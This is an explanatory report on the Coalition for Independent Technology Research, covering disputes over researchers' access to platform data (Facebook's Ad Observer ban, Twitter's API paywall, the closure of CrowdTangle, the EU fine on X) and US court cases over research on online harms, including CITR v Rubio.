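# The Coalition for Independent Technology Research and the dispute over outside study of platforms and AI

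## What the Coalition is and why researchers formed it

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) is a membership organisation for people who study how technology affects society and do not work for technology companies. Its members include academics, journalists and civil society investigators. They launched it in October 2022 to defend their right to do this work without permission from the companies they study. It has since campaigned for access to social media data, sued the US State Department over visa restrictions on researchers, and pressed AI developers to open their systems to outside inspection.

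It grew out of a quarrel over a browser extension.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began publishing the Ad Library, an archive of the advertisements on its platform. A visitor could look up who had paid for an ad, when it ran and where its viewers lived, but not how the advertiser had chosen its audience. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) set out to collect that missing information. Their team, Cybersecurity for Democracy, wrote Ad Observer, a browser extension for volunteers. When Facebook showed a volunteer an ad, the extension sent the team a copy of the ad and Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing it. Volunteers could also provide basic demographic details. The team combined these records with the Ad Library's in a searchable public database, the Ad Observatory. By October 2020 more than 6,500 people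 had volunteered, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the analyst Ben Thompson quoted in Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics*.

The team got the Ad Library's records through an application programming interface (API), a channel that a company builds so that outside programs can request its data on its conditions. Ad Observer instead read the ads from the page in the volunteer's browser. This is a form of scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages. Facebook's terms of service prohibited it. A company can limit an API, charge for it or close it, but to stop scraping it has to rely on detection, account bans and legal threats.

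Facebook wrote to the team on 16 October 2020, demanding that it stop and delete what it had gathered. On 3 August 2021 the company disabled the researchers' personal accounts and the project's pages and apps. It also cut off their access to its APIs (Wagner and Nix, 2021, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*).

The company's stated reason was privacy. Clark (2021), writing for Facebook in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, said the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and scraped usernames, links to user profiles and targeting explanations, some of which were not public. Clark said it also gathered data on people who had not installed it or agreed to the collection. Clark stressed that Facebook had warned the team before the launch in summer 2020 and that its October letter allowed 45 days to comply. The researchers also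 turned down Facebook's offer of a data set on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive than the scraped one.

Thompson had made the privacy case more sharply nine months earlier. A browser extension of this kind can read everything on a Facebook page, and almost any page includes posts by the volunteer's friends, who have not consented. Facebook was also under a consent decree, a binding settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an app had covertly collected personal data on millions of users. Critics had condemned Facebook for trusting an outsider's promises in that case, and Thompson thought they were now asking it to do the same again, though this outsider's purpose was plainly good.

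Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and consent screens, as it recounts in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. The reviewers found that Ad Observer collected ads, their targeting and related metadata, but no personal posts and nothing about friends. The code was open, so anyone could repeat the check. Mozilla was not neutral, since Facebook had shut down Mozilla's own ad-monitoring tools in 2019, but its finding does not contradict Thompson's, because the extension was able to read friends' posts but did not collect them. There is real disagreement about which of those facts should count, and an update can change code that has passed a review.

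Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* identified the people who had not consented as advertisers, whose ads were already public and whose details Facebook kept in its own archive. The researchers, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, replied that they had taken precautions against collecting users' names, ID numbers and friend lists.

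The legal argument was the weakest part of Facebook's case. Clark had tied the ban to the company's privacy programme under the FTC order. Two days later the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021). It said that the decree had not required the ban, that Facebook had since admitted this, and that the decree allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Thompson had read the decree the other way. The substitute data also had gaps. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2021) cited press reports that the data covered only the three months before the election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people, a serious omission for anyone studying narrowly targeted political messages.

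So Facebook could have made an exception and chose not to. Its remaining defence is that a platform would find it hard to tell which researchers are honest and should be exempt. Mozilla conceded that this was "not an easy task" and favoured a safe harbor, which would protect researchers who keep to stated rules.

### What the team had found about false content

In its founding document, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022) described the ban on Edelson's team as retaliation. It introduced the team by citing a different piece of work, which the Coalition said had shown that Facebook users engaged more with extreme falsehoods than with accurate posts.

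That research used data from CrowdTangle, Facebook's own tool for tracking public posts, rather than from Ad Observer. For *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook*, Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) gathered 7.5 million posts that 2,551 US news publishers made between August 2020 and January 2021, and counted the comments, shares and reactions on each. They used NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two services that rate news sites, to determine each publisher's political leaning and whether it had a reputation for spreading misinformation.

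Posts from publishers with a reputation for misinformation drew six times as much engagement as other posts. Their median engagement was higher in every political group, from far left to far right. They took 68.1 percent of all engagement with far-right publishers and 37.7 percent on the far left. After adjusting for the number of followers, misinformation publishers did better than their peers on the far left, the far right and the slight right, and worse in the centre and on the slight left. The adjusted results differed from the team's first results in March 2021, which NYU's *Fake news gets more engagement on Facebook* summarised as an advantage of up to 65 percent per follower on the far right and a penalty everywhere else.

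The founding document overstates the result a little. The researchers rated publishers rather than individual posts, so an accurate story from a site with a bad record counted as misinformation. Engagement also differs from reach, as Facebook objected in March 2021. Its statement, carried by WHYY's *Far-right misinformation is thriving on Facebook*, said that the content most people saw was much less partisan. The team could not check this because CrowdTangle had no figures on how many people saw a post. Edelson answered that the company could not appeal to data it refused to publish.

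### From a protest letter to an organisation

Three days after the ban, Edelson's colleagues published an open letter, *Standing with Laura Edelson in Support of Tech Industry Accountability Research* (2021). They pointed out that NYU's ethics board had approved Ad Observer, that volunteers gave informed consent and that the extension had passed an independent privacy audit. They rejected the comparison with Cambridge Analytica because the app in that case had worked covertly. They also described the ban as part of a long pattern among large technology firms and asked Facebook, other companies and regulators to act.

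So many people signed the letter that the organisers decided to build something lasting. A small group met in Washington in October 2021 and drafted a manifesto soon afterwards, but then deliberately slowed down. The founding document cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who observed that the internet makes it easy to assemble a crowd without the organising that would hold it together. A few dozen people discussed the plans online in May 2022, a smaller group formalised them in June, and the Coalition launched publicly that October, fourteen months after the letter.

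Four convenors ran the Coalition: J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University; the political scientist Rebekah Tromble; Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project; and Alex Abdo, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute. All four signed the founding statement, *Manifesto*, along with six others, including the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on online abuse and disinformation, was an early institutional member.

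The founders promised six kinds of activity:

- mutual defence of researchers under attack
- publicity for the value of independent research, including interviews with journalists whose own ethics codes keep them out of an advocacy group
- standards and oversight, starting with a proposal for a code of conduct
- advocacy on federal and state policy
- communities of practice, among them a network of the engineers who build data-collection tools
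- a working group to enlarge the pool of money that does not come from industry

The founders intended the code of conduct to address the problem that Facebook's defenders had raised. It would set out how outsiders could vet projects in advance for ethics and privacy, with more scrutiny for riskier work, and would cover research done with or without a company's permission.

### Leadership, members and money

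The Coalition's board appointed Brandi Geurkink as its first executive director in December 2023. She had sat on the board since February 2022 and came from the Mozilla Foundation, where she had campaigned for researchers' access to data and created YouTube Regrets. Volunteers in that project reported videos that YouTube had recommended and that they regretted watching. The foundation calls it the largest community-driven audit of YouTube's recommendation algorithm. Like Ad Observer, it asked users to share what they had seen because the companies kept that data secret.

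The founding document listed crisis response, advocacy and communications as the Coalition's public tasks, and Geurkink's first statements in the job described similar priorities. In *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition*, a January 2024 interview with Hendrix (2024), she emphasized crisis support most. She said that lawsuits, subpoenas and mass requests for records worked by making researchers choose safer topics, and that people withstand such pressure better when colleagues support them. On policy, she complained that platforms could withdraw data at will because no law secured access in the public interest. In May, Geurkink (2024) added that she was looking for debates that the industry still dominated, where independent experts could be heard. She was still executive director in July 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute quoted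 her on a judge's ruling for the Coalition in *CITR v Rubio* (2026), its suit against the State Department.

By its own count, the Coalition's membership has grown more than tenfold. It started with just under 50 members, almost all in the United States, and had more than 300 individuals and 50 research groups when Geurkink was appointed. Forbes' *Public Interest Tech Research Vs. Corporate Studies* (September 2025) repeated the Coalition's figure of more than 471 people in over 45 countries. The Coalition's *Deepening our Work in Europe* (2026) puts the latest number at more than 590 researchers on six continents, over a third of them in Europe. These totals measure reach better than commitment, because membership is free and members need not support every position the Coalition takes.

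Members do not vote. Under the early rules, dated November 2021, an organising team decided on proposals by majority at fortnightly calls, and the convenors controlled the money. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Join Us* page, staff now run the organisation under Geurkink, and a board oversees them. The founders are still involved; Tromble (2025), for example, signed *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* as a member of the executive board. Members choose which statements to sign, so a Coalition position represents its staff, its board and the members who signed it.

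Geurkink was the first employee. In October 2026 the Coalition announced that Claire Pershan, previously head of European advocacy at the Mozilla Foundation, had joined to lead a programme in Europe. Her job is to help researchers prepare for legal threats, reach a wider public and build ties across the continent. The programme's funders are Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, and Luminate, a philanthropy established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The announcement does not include the amounts, and the Coalition is still looking for other funders. Outsiders cannot easily find out the Coalition's overall budget. Its donation page describes it as a fiscally sponsored project of Aspiration, a US non-profit through which it receives tax-deductible gifts, and such projects do not normally file their own tax returns.

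### What "independent" means

Hendrix, himself a member, asked Geurkink in 2024 whether independence ruled out taking money from platforms, using their data or having any relationship with them. She replied that the Coalition had deliberately chosen a "big tent". Members could not be employees of technology companies, but some worked under data-sharing agreements with platforms, often because there was no other way to get the data. Others scraped data or built plugins against the companies' wishes. She did not address whether members could take money from platforms.

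The description that accompanied the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) describes members more narrowly, as "independent tech researchers who don't take funding from Big Tech". The two statements can both be true, since a researcher may accept a platform's data and refuse its grants. But the published membership rules do not guarantee that all of the nearly 600 members refuse such funding.

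Under those rules, current staff of technology companies cannot join, though they may become "Allies". Applicants must disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from any activity in which their personal interests in the industry might interfere. Neither the rules nor the code of conduct that applicants accept, which covers harassment, confidentiality and credit for ideas, bans industry funding. A researcher with a corporate grant could apparently join by declaring it. The Coalition may screen out such people when it reviews applications, but the published conditions do not require it to.

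The Coalition describes its members as free from Big Tech money, but does not make this a condition of membership. Under its published rules, "independent" means not employed by a technology company and open about other ties. This gap matters more for the Coalition than it would for most organisations, because its founders argued that corporate funding had "captured the focus of thousands of researchers".

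## Who controls access to platform data: the Twitter and CrowdTangle campaigns

Most research on social media depends on data that a company has agreed to release. The Coalition wants public-interest researchers to have a legal right to that data. Geurkink told Hendrix in January 2024 that access "should just be a right that should already exist" and that researchers were spending time on policy filings when they should have been doing research.

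X, formerly Twitter, defended the opposite view in an EU investigation, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out its arguments. X argued that public posts can still be sensitive, because users later delete some, courts order others removed, and analysing many posts together can reveal things that no single post does. It also said that someone could pose as a researcher to collect information for a business or a hostile government. X added that third parties could gain a commercial advantage from the data, and that paying for research data was so normal that funders gave grants for it.

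The privacy argument has some merit, because a researcher's copy may keep posts that users have since deleted. But X was selling access to the same posts to anyone who would pay, so it had little basis for objecting to outsiders holding them.

### Twitter ends free access

Twitter opened its API in 2006 and, for most purposes, let researchers read public tweets through it for free. Researchers had used the data in more than 17,500 papers since 2020, according to a letter to Elon Musk that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2023) published. On 2 February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end in a week.

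*Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Musk wanted to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators". Kaicheng Yang, who led the development of Botometer, a public tool for spotting automated accounts, doubted that charging for API access would do this. Researchers who hunt for bots depended on the API, but many bot makers avoid it, Yang said, and run simulated Android phones that operate the ordinary Twitter app.

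The Coalition, then four months old, published an open letter on 6 February. It asked Twitter to keep its APIs "easily accessible for journalists, academics, and civil society", and asked policymakers to require access by law. The Coalition also used its sign-up form to collect details of threatened projects and organise mutual aid between research groups. The Knight Institute counted more than 83 organisations and 450 individuals among the signatories. CITAP's *Twitter API access fees threaten research* put the number of institutions above 100, perhaps because the form was still open.

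Twitter postponed the change several times and published its prices on 29 March. The Basic tier cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 tweets. Enterprise access cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. Twitter kept a free tier, but it only allowed users to post tweets, not read them.

The Coalition replied on 3 April with a second letter, which Joshua Benton reprinted in Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). Researchers answering its questionnaire had listed over 250 projects that the new prices would jeopardise, and at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and software, would end. The Coalition said that it had given mutual aid to nearly 50 projects and had supported the German National Library's effort to archive German-language tweets. It also said that $100 would no longer buy enough data to study the 535 members of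 the US Congress, since 10,000 tweets a month come to fewer than 19 per member.

Sources differ on how many tweets academics could collect before the limit was cut. Benton gave the free academic allowance as 100 million tweets a month. But Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes a later limit of 1 million as a tenfold cut, which implies an allowance of 10 million. The lower figure is probably right for the academic programme. The higher one matches a different product, the free stream of 1 percent of all tweets. The Coalition put a 10 percent sample at roughly a billion tweets a month, so 1 percent would be about 100 million.

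Even on the lower figure, the change was drastic. A researcher who used the full academic allowance could collect 10 million tweets in one month. At 10,000 tweets a month, the same collection would take about 83 years and cost $100,000. The Coalition's letter did not include the price of a Pro tier, which was $5,000 a month. Fabbri gives that tier's limit as 1 million tweets a month, so the collection would take ten months and cost $50,000.

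The letters did not persuade Twitter. The company said it was "looking at new ways to continue serving" academics, but began cutting off users who did not pay, according to a press report reproduced in IDDP's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*. When journalists asked for comment on the April letter, Twitter's press address automatically replied with a poop emoji (ABC 17 News' *Academic researchers blast Twitter’s data paywall as ‘outrageously expensive’*).

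The Coalition's figure of 250 projects was a forecast of how many would be stopped, based on responses to an appeal for examples. The European Commission later counted over a hundred projects, some with EU grants, that researchers had halted or cancelled between April and November 2023. It called this a conservative estimate. Its main source was a survey supplied by a researcher it does not name, so the count may not be independent of the Coalition's network. Still, the count supports the Coalition's claim that the damage was large, though not the full figure. Some of the loss is permanent, because the posts that matter most to this field, such as disinformation and hate speech, often disappear within weeks.

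Reddit restricted its API in the same year. Geurkink told Hendrix that platforms had put public posts behind paywalls because the posts had become more valuable now that AI developers wanted text for training language models. She did not think the companies were always trying to keep researchers out. Reddit invited researchers to apply for more access, but she said, without giving numbers, that "virtually no researchers" had heard back.

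### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

Meta closed its free tool, CrowdTangle, rather than charging for it. CrowdTangle let people follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram in real time, and Edelson's team had used it in its study of misinformation publishers. Journalists, researchers and election observers used it, according to CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election, and offer the Meta Content Library in its place.

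The Coalition had led the Twitter protest, but others led the CrowdTangle campaign, and the Coalition was one of many signatories to the Mozilla Foundation's *Open Letter To Meta*. The Center for American Progress and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue wrote a separate letter in May on behalf of 51 organisations and researchers (Center for American Progress (2024)). In July ten members of Congress from both parties, led by Coons and Cassidy (2024), asked Meta to wait at least six months, but Meta closed CrowdTangle on the planned date. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported that day that more than 50,000 people had signed letters and petitions. Geurkink told reporters that Meta had shut down "one of the best tools that civil society had" for monitoring hate speech and election interference.

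The two tools differ most in who may use them. Meta excluded news publishers and anyone with commercial interests from the new one (Axios' *Lawmakers ask Meta to delay shutting down CrowdTangle* (2024)). For the Coalition's journalists, better data could not make up for losing access.

Axios' *Meta move to shutdown election disinformation tool sparks alarm* (2024) reports further complaints from the groups behind the May letter. They said the Content Library had stricter rules on using data and that its interface could search only for posts, whereas CrowdTangle users could also study particular accounts and see trends over time. It was also unclear whether members of a research team could share their searches. The groups were campaigning to save CrowdTangle, and their list describes missing features but does not measure how much research each loss would prevent.

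Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, called the claims in the Mozilla letter "just wrong". He said that academic and nonprofit institutions, including nonprofit election experts, could apply for access, and that Meta had designed the Content Library to eventually become more comprehensive than CrowdTangle (Nieman Lab (2024)). He did not mention journalists. A more comprehensive tool would have been welcome, since CrowdTangle lacked viewing figures, but Stone's answer implied that the Content Library might not reach that point before CrowdTangle closed.

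### What European law requires

In the EU, researchers no longer have to rely entirely on a company's goodwill. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the bloc's law on online platforms, places special duties on services with more than 45 million users there. The EU has designated about 25 such services so far, including ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services. Article 40 gives researchers one route to public data and another to data that only the company can see.

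| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests; the Commission says they need no institution | Researchers at a research organisation who are independent of commercial interests |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU home country, usually Ireland |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying systemic risks in the EU |
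| Position in September 2026 | Many applications refused or still pending | No applications approved |

"Systemic risks" include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. Applicants must also disclose their funding, protect personal data and show that they need the data they request.

Researchers must do much more to get non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk on the process by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Researchers need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and security that meets international standards, and they must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data a company holds, because the data catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. The regulators question applicants over several rounds.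 Part of the delay arose because the Commission did not publish draft rules until October 2024.

The Coalition tried to shape these rules early, joining several other organisations in the summer of 2023 in a submission to the Commission on the kinds of public data that platforms should have to provide. Geurkink also argued that the Act let researchers anywhere in the world study risks to the EU. X disagreed and turned down applicants from outside the EU. The Commission has since read the law as Geurkink did.

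### X's record and the EU fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for researchers' access to public data, €35 million for X's archive of advertisements, which researchers also use, and €45 million for the misleading blue "verified" checkmarks. Most of the fine therefore concerned outsiders' ability to examine the platform, although the Commission treated the checkmarks as the most serious breach.

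The case is also the best available evidence on whether company-run access is enough, because the investigators could demand X's internal records. When the DSA began to apply to X in August 2023, researchers could either buy commercial access or write to a general email address. X said it would have given free access to anyone who qualified and asked through that address. None of the researchers the European Commission interviewed had known this was possible.

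X introduced an application form on 9 November, four weeks after the Commission sent its first questions. The Coalition's letters had produced nothing comparable in nine months. Researchers submitted 143 applications by the end of the year, but X approved none before 26 January 2024. By May it had rejected 95.8 percent of applications, according to Fabbri.

X usually refused applications on the ground that the project would not use the data "solely" to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission answered that "solely" limits the purpose of the research, not its subject. It listed 12 rejected applications that seemed to qualify and examined four in depth. X had three employees reviewing applications, all of whom had other duties. One successful applicant deliberately wrote a proposal too narrow for X to refuse, and X still asked three times for confirmation that the project was about misinformation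 in elections and not misinformation in general. A rejection rate would not include this loss, since the researcher got the data but gave up the broader study.

X objected that four cases were too few to prove anything and that the Commission had picked them because they looked bad. It also attacked a survey by the European New School and the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, that had criticised X's refusals. Researchers had volunteered their own cases for the survey, which gave no sample size. These are fair criticisms, and they apply to any tally that relies on disappointed applicants to come forward. But X's own records show that it approved nobody for eleven weeks, which these criticisms do not explain.

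Approved researchers received the Pro tier free for six months, with a limit of 1 million tweets a month. X's terms banned scraping, and one researcher told the Commission that ethics boards were unlikely to approve projects that broke a platform's terms. The Commission considered scraping necessary for studying what the recommendation system shows a particular user, which an API does not reveal.

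Independent collection also lets researchers check whether a company's data is complete. The Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris compared the ads that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024 with X's public archive, and found only 58 percent of them there. Fabbri reports that the Commission's own research supported this result. The missing ads probably came from suspended or deleted accounts, which researchers looking for scams would most want to see.

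X was an extreme case. The Commission noted that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn gave qualifying researchers free access, so company-run programmes need not fail as X's did. But Weller found that platforms still disagree about which data counts as public and that their application processes vary widely. The DSA gives researchers a right of access but, for public data, lets the company under study decide who qualifies. X's record suggests that this is the law's weak point and that the right has little effect until a regulator enforces it.

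### Access in late 2026

Enforcement has produced some concessions from X. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised to give eligible researchers free access, screen them faster and stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping public data. The national regulators' joint board had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit.

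X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A ruling for X could remove the legal basis for the plan. National courts can enforce the DSA too. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a Dutch case that made Meta change its interfaces in the Netherlands, though the case concerned users' right to a feed without profiling, not research data.

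Researchers who do not qualify under the DSA have to pay X's commercial rates. When the Commission checked in June 2024, Enterprise access still started at $42,000 a month.

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. In 2022 Representative Lori Trahan and colleagues proposed the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act in the House, and Senators Coons, Portman, Klobuchar and Cassidy introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the Senate. Both bills would have required platforms to give researchers access to data, but neither became law. When Twitter raised its prices and Meta closed CrowdTangle, several of the same sponsors could only write to the companies, as the Coalition had done. American academics can now use Article 40 to request data on risks to European elections, but they have no such right for US elections.

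## Whether research on online harms is protected speech or censorship: the court cases

Researchers who obtain platform data can still get into trouble for what they publish and recommend. Some US officials and members of Congress believe people who study false or hateful posts help governments and platforms silence Americans. The Coalition believes that studying platforms and urging them to change is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government punishment. It has argued this in several court cases since 2023, losing one in Texas and winning a preliminary ruling against the State Department in July 2026.

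### What each side means by censorship

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a platform may delete a lawful post but an official may not force it to. The researchers' critics suspect officials of evading this rule by working through universities and charities. Their main example is the Election Integrity Partnership, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington tracked falsehoods about the 2020 and 2022 US elections. In November 2023 a House Judiciary Committee report accused the partnership of colluding with federal agencies to "censor Americans' online speech". The partnership did report posts to platforms, which by its own account acted on about a third of the links it sent, mostly by adding labels.

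The critics also worry about the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives some organisations the status of "trusted flagger" to report posts that may be illegal under European law. One is HateAid, a German non-profit that supports victims of online abuse. The House committee argued in July 2025 that such groups may flag content in the hope that platforms will censor it. If a platform then applies a European rule worldwide, Americans lose access to posts that their own government could not lawfully have removed.

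The Coalition for Independent Technology Research answers the charge of censorship most fully in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It argues that a researcher who asks a company to remove a post is expressing an opinion, which the company can ignore, and that the company's decision is an editorial judgment. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the government may not interfere with such judgments to improve the balance of opinion. The Coalition adds that its members disagree about moderation and that some want less of it.

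Both sides object to officials coercing platforms. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. The Coalition filed an amicus brief, a written argument from a non-party, agreeing that officials may not coerce platforms. The case directly affected researchers because the trial judge had barred officials from working with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a restriction that an appeals court later lifted. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. They had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. The Court therefore never decided whether the administration had coerced the platforms or only tried to persuade them.

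### Subpoenas and lawsuits against researchers

An investigation can stop research even if no court finds that the researchers did anything wrong. The House committee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory in April 2023. A month later America First Legal, a group co-founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued over the partnership's work, which it called a "mass-censorship program". The partnership gave up work on future elections. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the Observatory, one of the Coalition's early members, lost its funding and its leaders and had wound down by mid-2024. Lawyers call this kind of harm a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or research because they fear punishment.

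In June 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that belongs to the Coalition, published research on hate speech on X. X sued in July, alleging that CCDH had broken contracts in collecting its data as part of a campaign to censor opinions it disliked. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit, concluding that X's real aim was to punish CCDH for its speech. X appealed. The House committee had meanwhile subpoenaed CCDH as well.

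AI developers have also used subpoenas. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI demanded documents from several non-profits that had criticised it. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Some replied that they had no connection with him and that the demands were meant to intimidate them.

The Coalition filed another amicus brief in *Media Matters v. FTC*. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, had reported that X placed companies' advertisements beside extremist posts. In May 2025, the FTC demanded Media Matters' records as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the reporting. The Coalition's own case, about government threats to deport people, would soon be heard in the same courthouse.

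### How a visa policy reached researchers

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy that allowed the State Department to refuse visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in," censorship of protected expression in the United States, and to their immediate families. The examples listed in an internal memorandum were all government actions: threatening to arrest people for what they posted on American platforms, fining the platforms, detaining their employees and demanding users' private data.

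The department first used the policy in July, against Brazil. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court had ordered X to shut down there in 2024, after the company was slow to remove accounts accused of undermining Brazilian democracy. Rubio revoked the visas of Moraes, seven other judges and members of their families.

On December 2nd, according to press reports, the department sent consular officers a cable about applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to search applicants' work histories, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in fact-checking, content moderation, countering misinformation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's name for protecting users from abuse and fraud. If they found any, they were to try to declare the applicant ineligible.

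Three days later the EU fined X, partly for denying data to researchers. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Under Secretary Sarah Rogers then sent Rubio a memorandum of possible responses. In it, she recommended finding two lawful permanent U.S. residents deportable, including Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH. The grounds included Ahmed's support for a HateAid petition to the European Commission to secure researchers' access to platform data, a goal the Coalition had spent three years campaigning for.

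Rubio found Ahmed deportable on 19 December. On the 23rd the department announced entry bans on five Europeans:

- Thierry Breton, a former European Commissioner, who had warned Musk about X's duties under EU law in 2024
- Ahmed, whose organisation had studied hate speech and anti-vaccine posts
- Clare Melford, who leads the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated news sites for their risk of disinformation
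- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who lead HateAid

Rubio wrote that the department was ready to expand the list "if others do not reverse course". Ahmed's and Melford's organisations both belonged to the Coalition. Ahmed sued separately in New York, where a judge temporarily barred the government from arresting or detaining him.

The Coalition sued Rubio, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General on 9 March 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute and Protect Democracy, a non-profit legal group, represented it. Alex Abdo, one of the Knight lawyers, was a founding convenor of the Coalition. The case went to Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Poynter Institute and the Integrity Institute filed supporting briefs (Hefter and Ligon, 2026, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*).

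### One policy or separate decisions

Boasberg first had to decide what the Coalition was challenging. The government described a narrow visa rule and a separate, individual decision about Ahmed. Courts give officials wide latitude over individual immigration decisions, and Congress has barred trial courts from hearing challenges to most of those decisions.

Boasberg found a single policy, mainly because officials had described it as one. Rubio had written that the decision on Ahmed rested on "the same foreign policy objectives" as the May announcement, and Rogers had told Congress that Ahmed was a target of the department's "sanctions policy". At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that the decision shared the policy's objectives but was not based on the policy, which Boasberg called "a distinction without a difference". It did not help the government that Rubio had considered Ahmed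 individually, because the law requires the same personal decision before the Secretary can refuse entry to someone over lawful speech, and the government accepted that entry bans were part of the policy.

The government also cited four provisions of immigration law that limit what courts can review or order. Three of them send challenges to a person's visa or removal through other channels. Boasberg held that they did not apply, because the Coalition has no visa, cannot be deported and was not asking the court to review anyone's case. A member who gave up research out of fear might never face a deportation hearing, and so would have no other chance to raise the constitutional question.

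### How the Coalition proved that it was harmed

The government's main defence was that the Coalition had suffered no injury, because the policy did not regulate the organisation and any losses came from members' voluntary choices. It dismissed the members' fears as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning anxiety supported only by their own word.

The Coalition replied with evidence about its daily work, much of it from Geurkink's sworn declaration. It had suspended its events in the United States and shelved planned workshops on data access. It was splitting its 2026 summit into one meeting abroad and one at home so that nobody would have to cross a border, which added tens of thousands of dollars to the cost. Noncitizen members would not put their names to its report on the state of the field. Some had asked the Coalition to take them off its website, and many no longer signed in at meetings.

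Boasberg held that this was enough for standing. An organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy it dislikes, but the Coalition was paying to keep existing work going. He granted that the argument about members' choices had "some force", but an injury still counts if it follows from a predictable reaction to government action, and Rubio had publicly told people in this field to change course. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had failed on a similar point because they could not connect officials' words to the platforms' decisions.

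The Coalition estimated that 30 to 40 of its members were noncitizens living in the United States. It described five of them anonymously in its complaint. One, a professor who had written a book on disinformation, held no public events to promote it. Another, a developer, stopped presenting software as a way to detect misinformation. These accounts are specific, but they come from people with an interest in the case and cannot show how common such changes were.

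Some members stayed away from the Coalition's Berlin summit in September 2025, three months before the cable and the action against the five Europeans. The May announcement may have frightened them, but the Coalition says that arrests of other noncitizens over their speech had made the fear worse, so the policy was probably not the only cause. The link between the policy and members' fear is stronger after December, because by then the government had punished people for the same kind of work.

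### Why the judge found viewpoint discrimination likely

Courts almost never allow viewpoint discrimination, in which the government burdens people on one side of a debate because of the opinion they express. To test for it, Boasberg imagined a noncitizen who campaigned for less moderation. That person would have had no comparable reason to fear the policy, which put at risk only people who wanted platforms to moderate more, label falsehoods or share data with researchers.

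The government answered that it was regulating conduct, specifically helping foreign censorship. Its lawyer told the court that someone who merely advocated moderation and had no ties to a foreign government had "nothing to fear". This assurance would have limited the policy, but the lawyer could not reconcile it with the December cases. Asked about them, the lawyer said it would not be "fair to rely on those five" because the government did not have the full records available. Boasberg replied that officials could not cite five people as examples of the policy and then deny that the examples showed anything about it.

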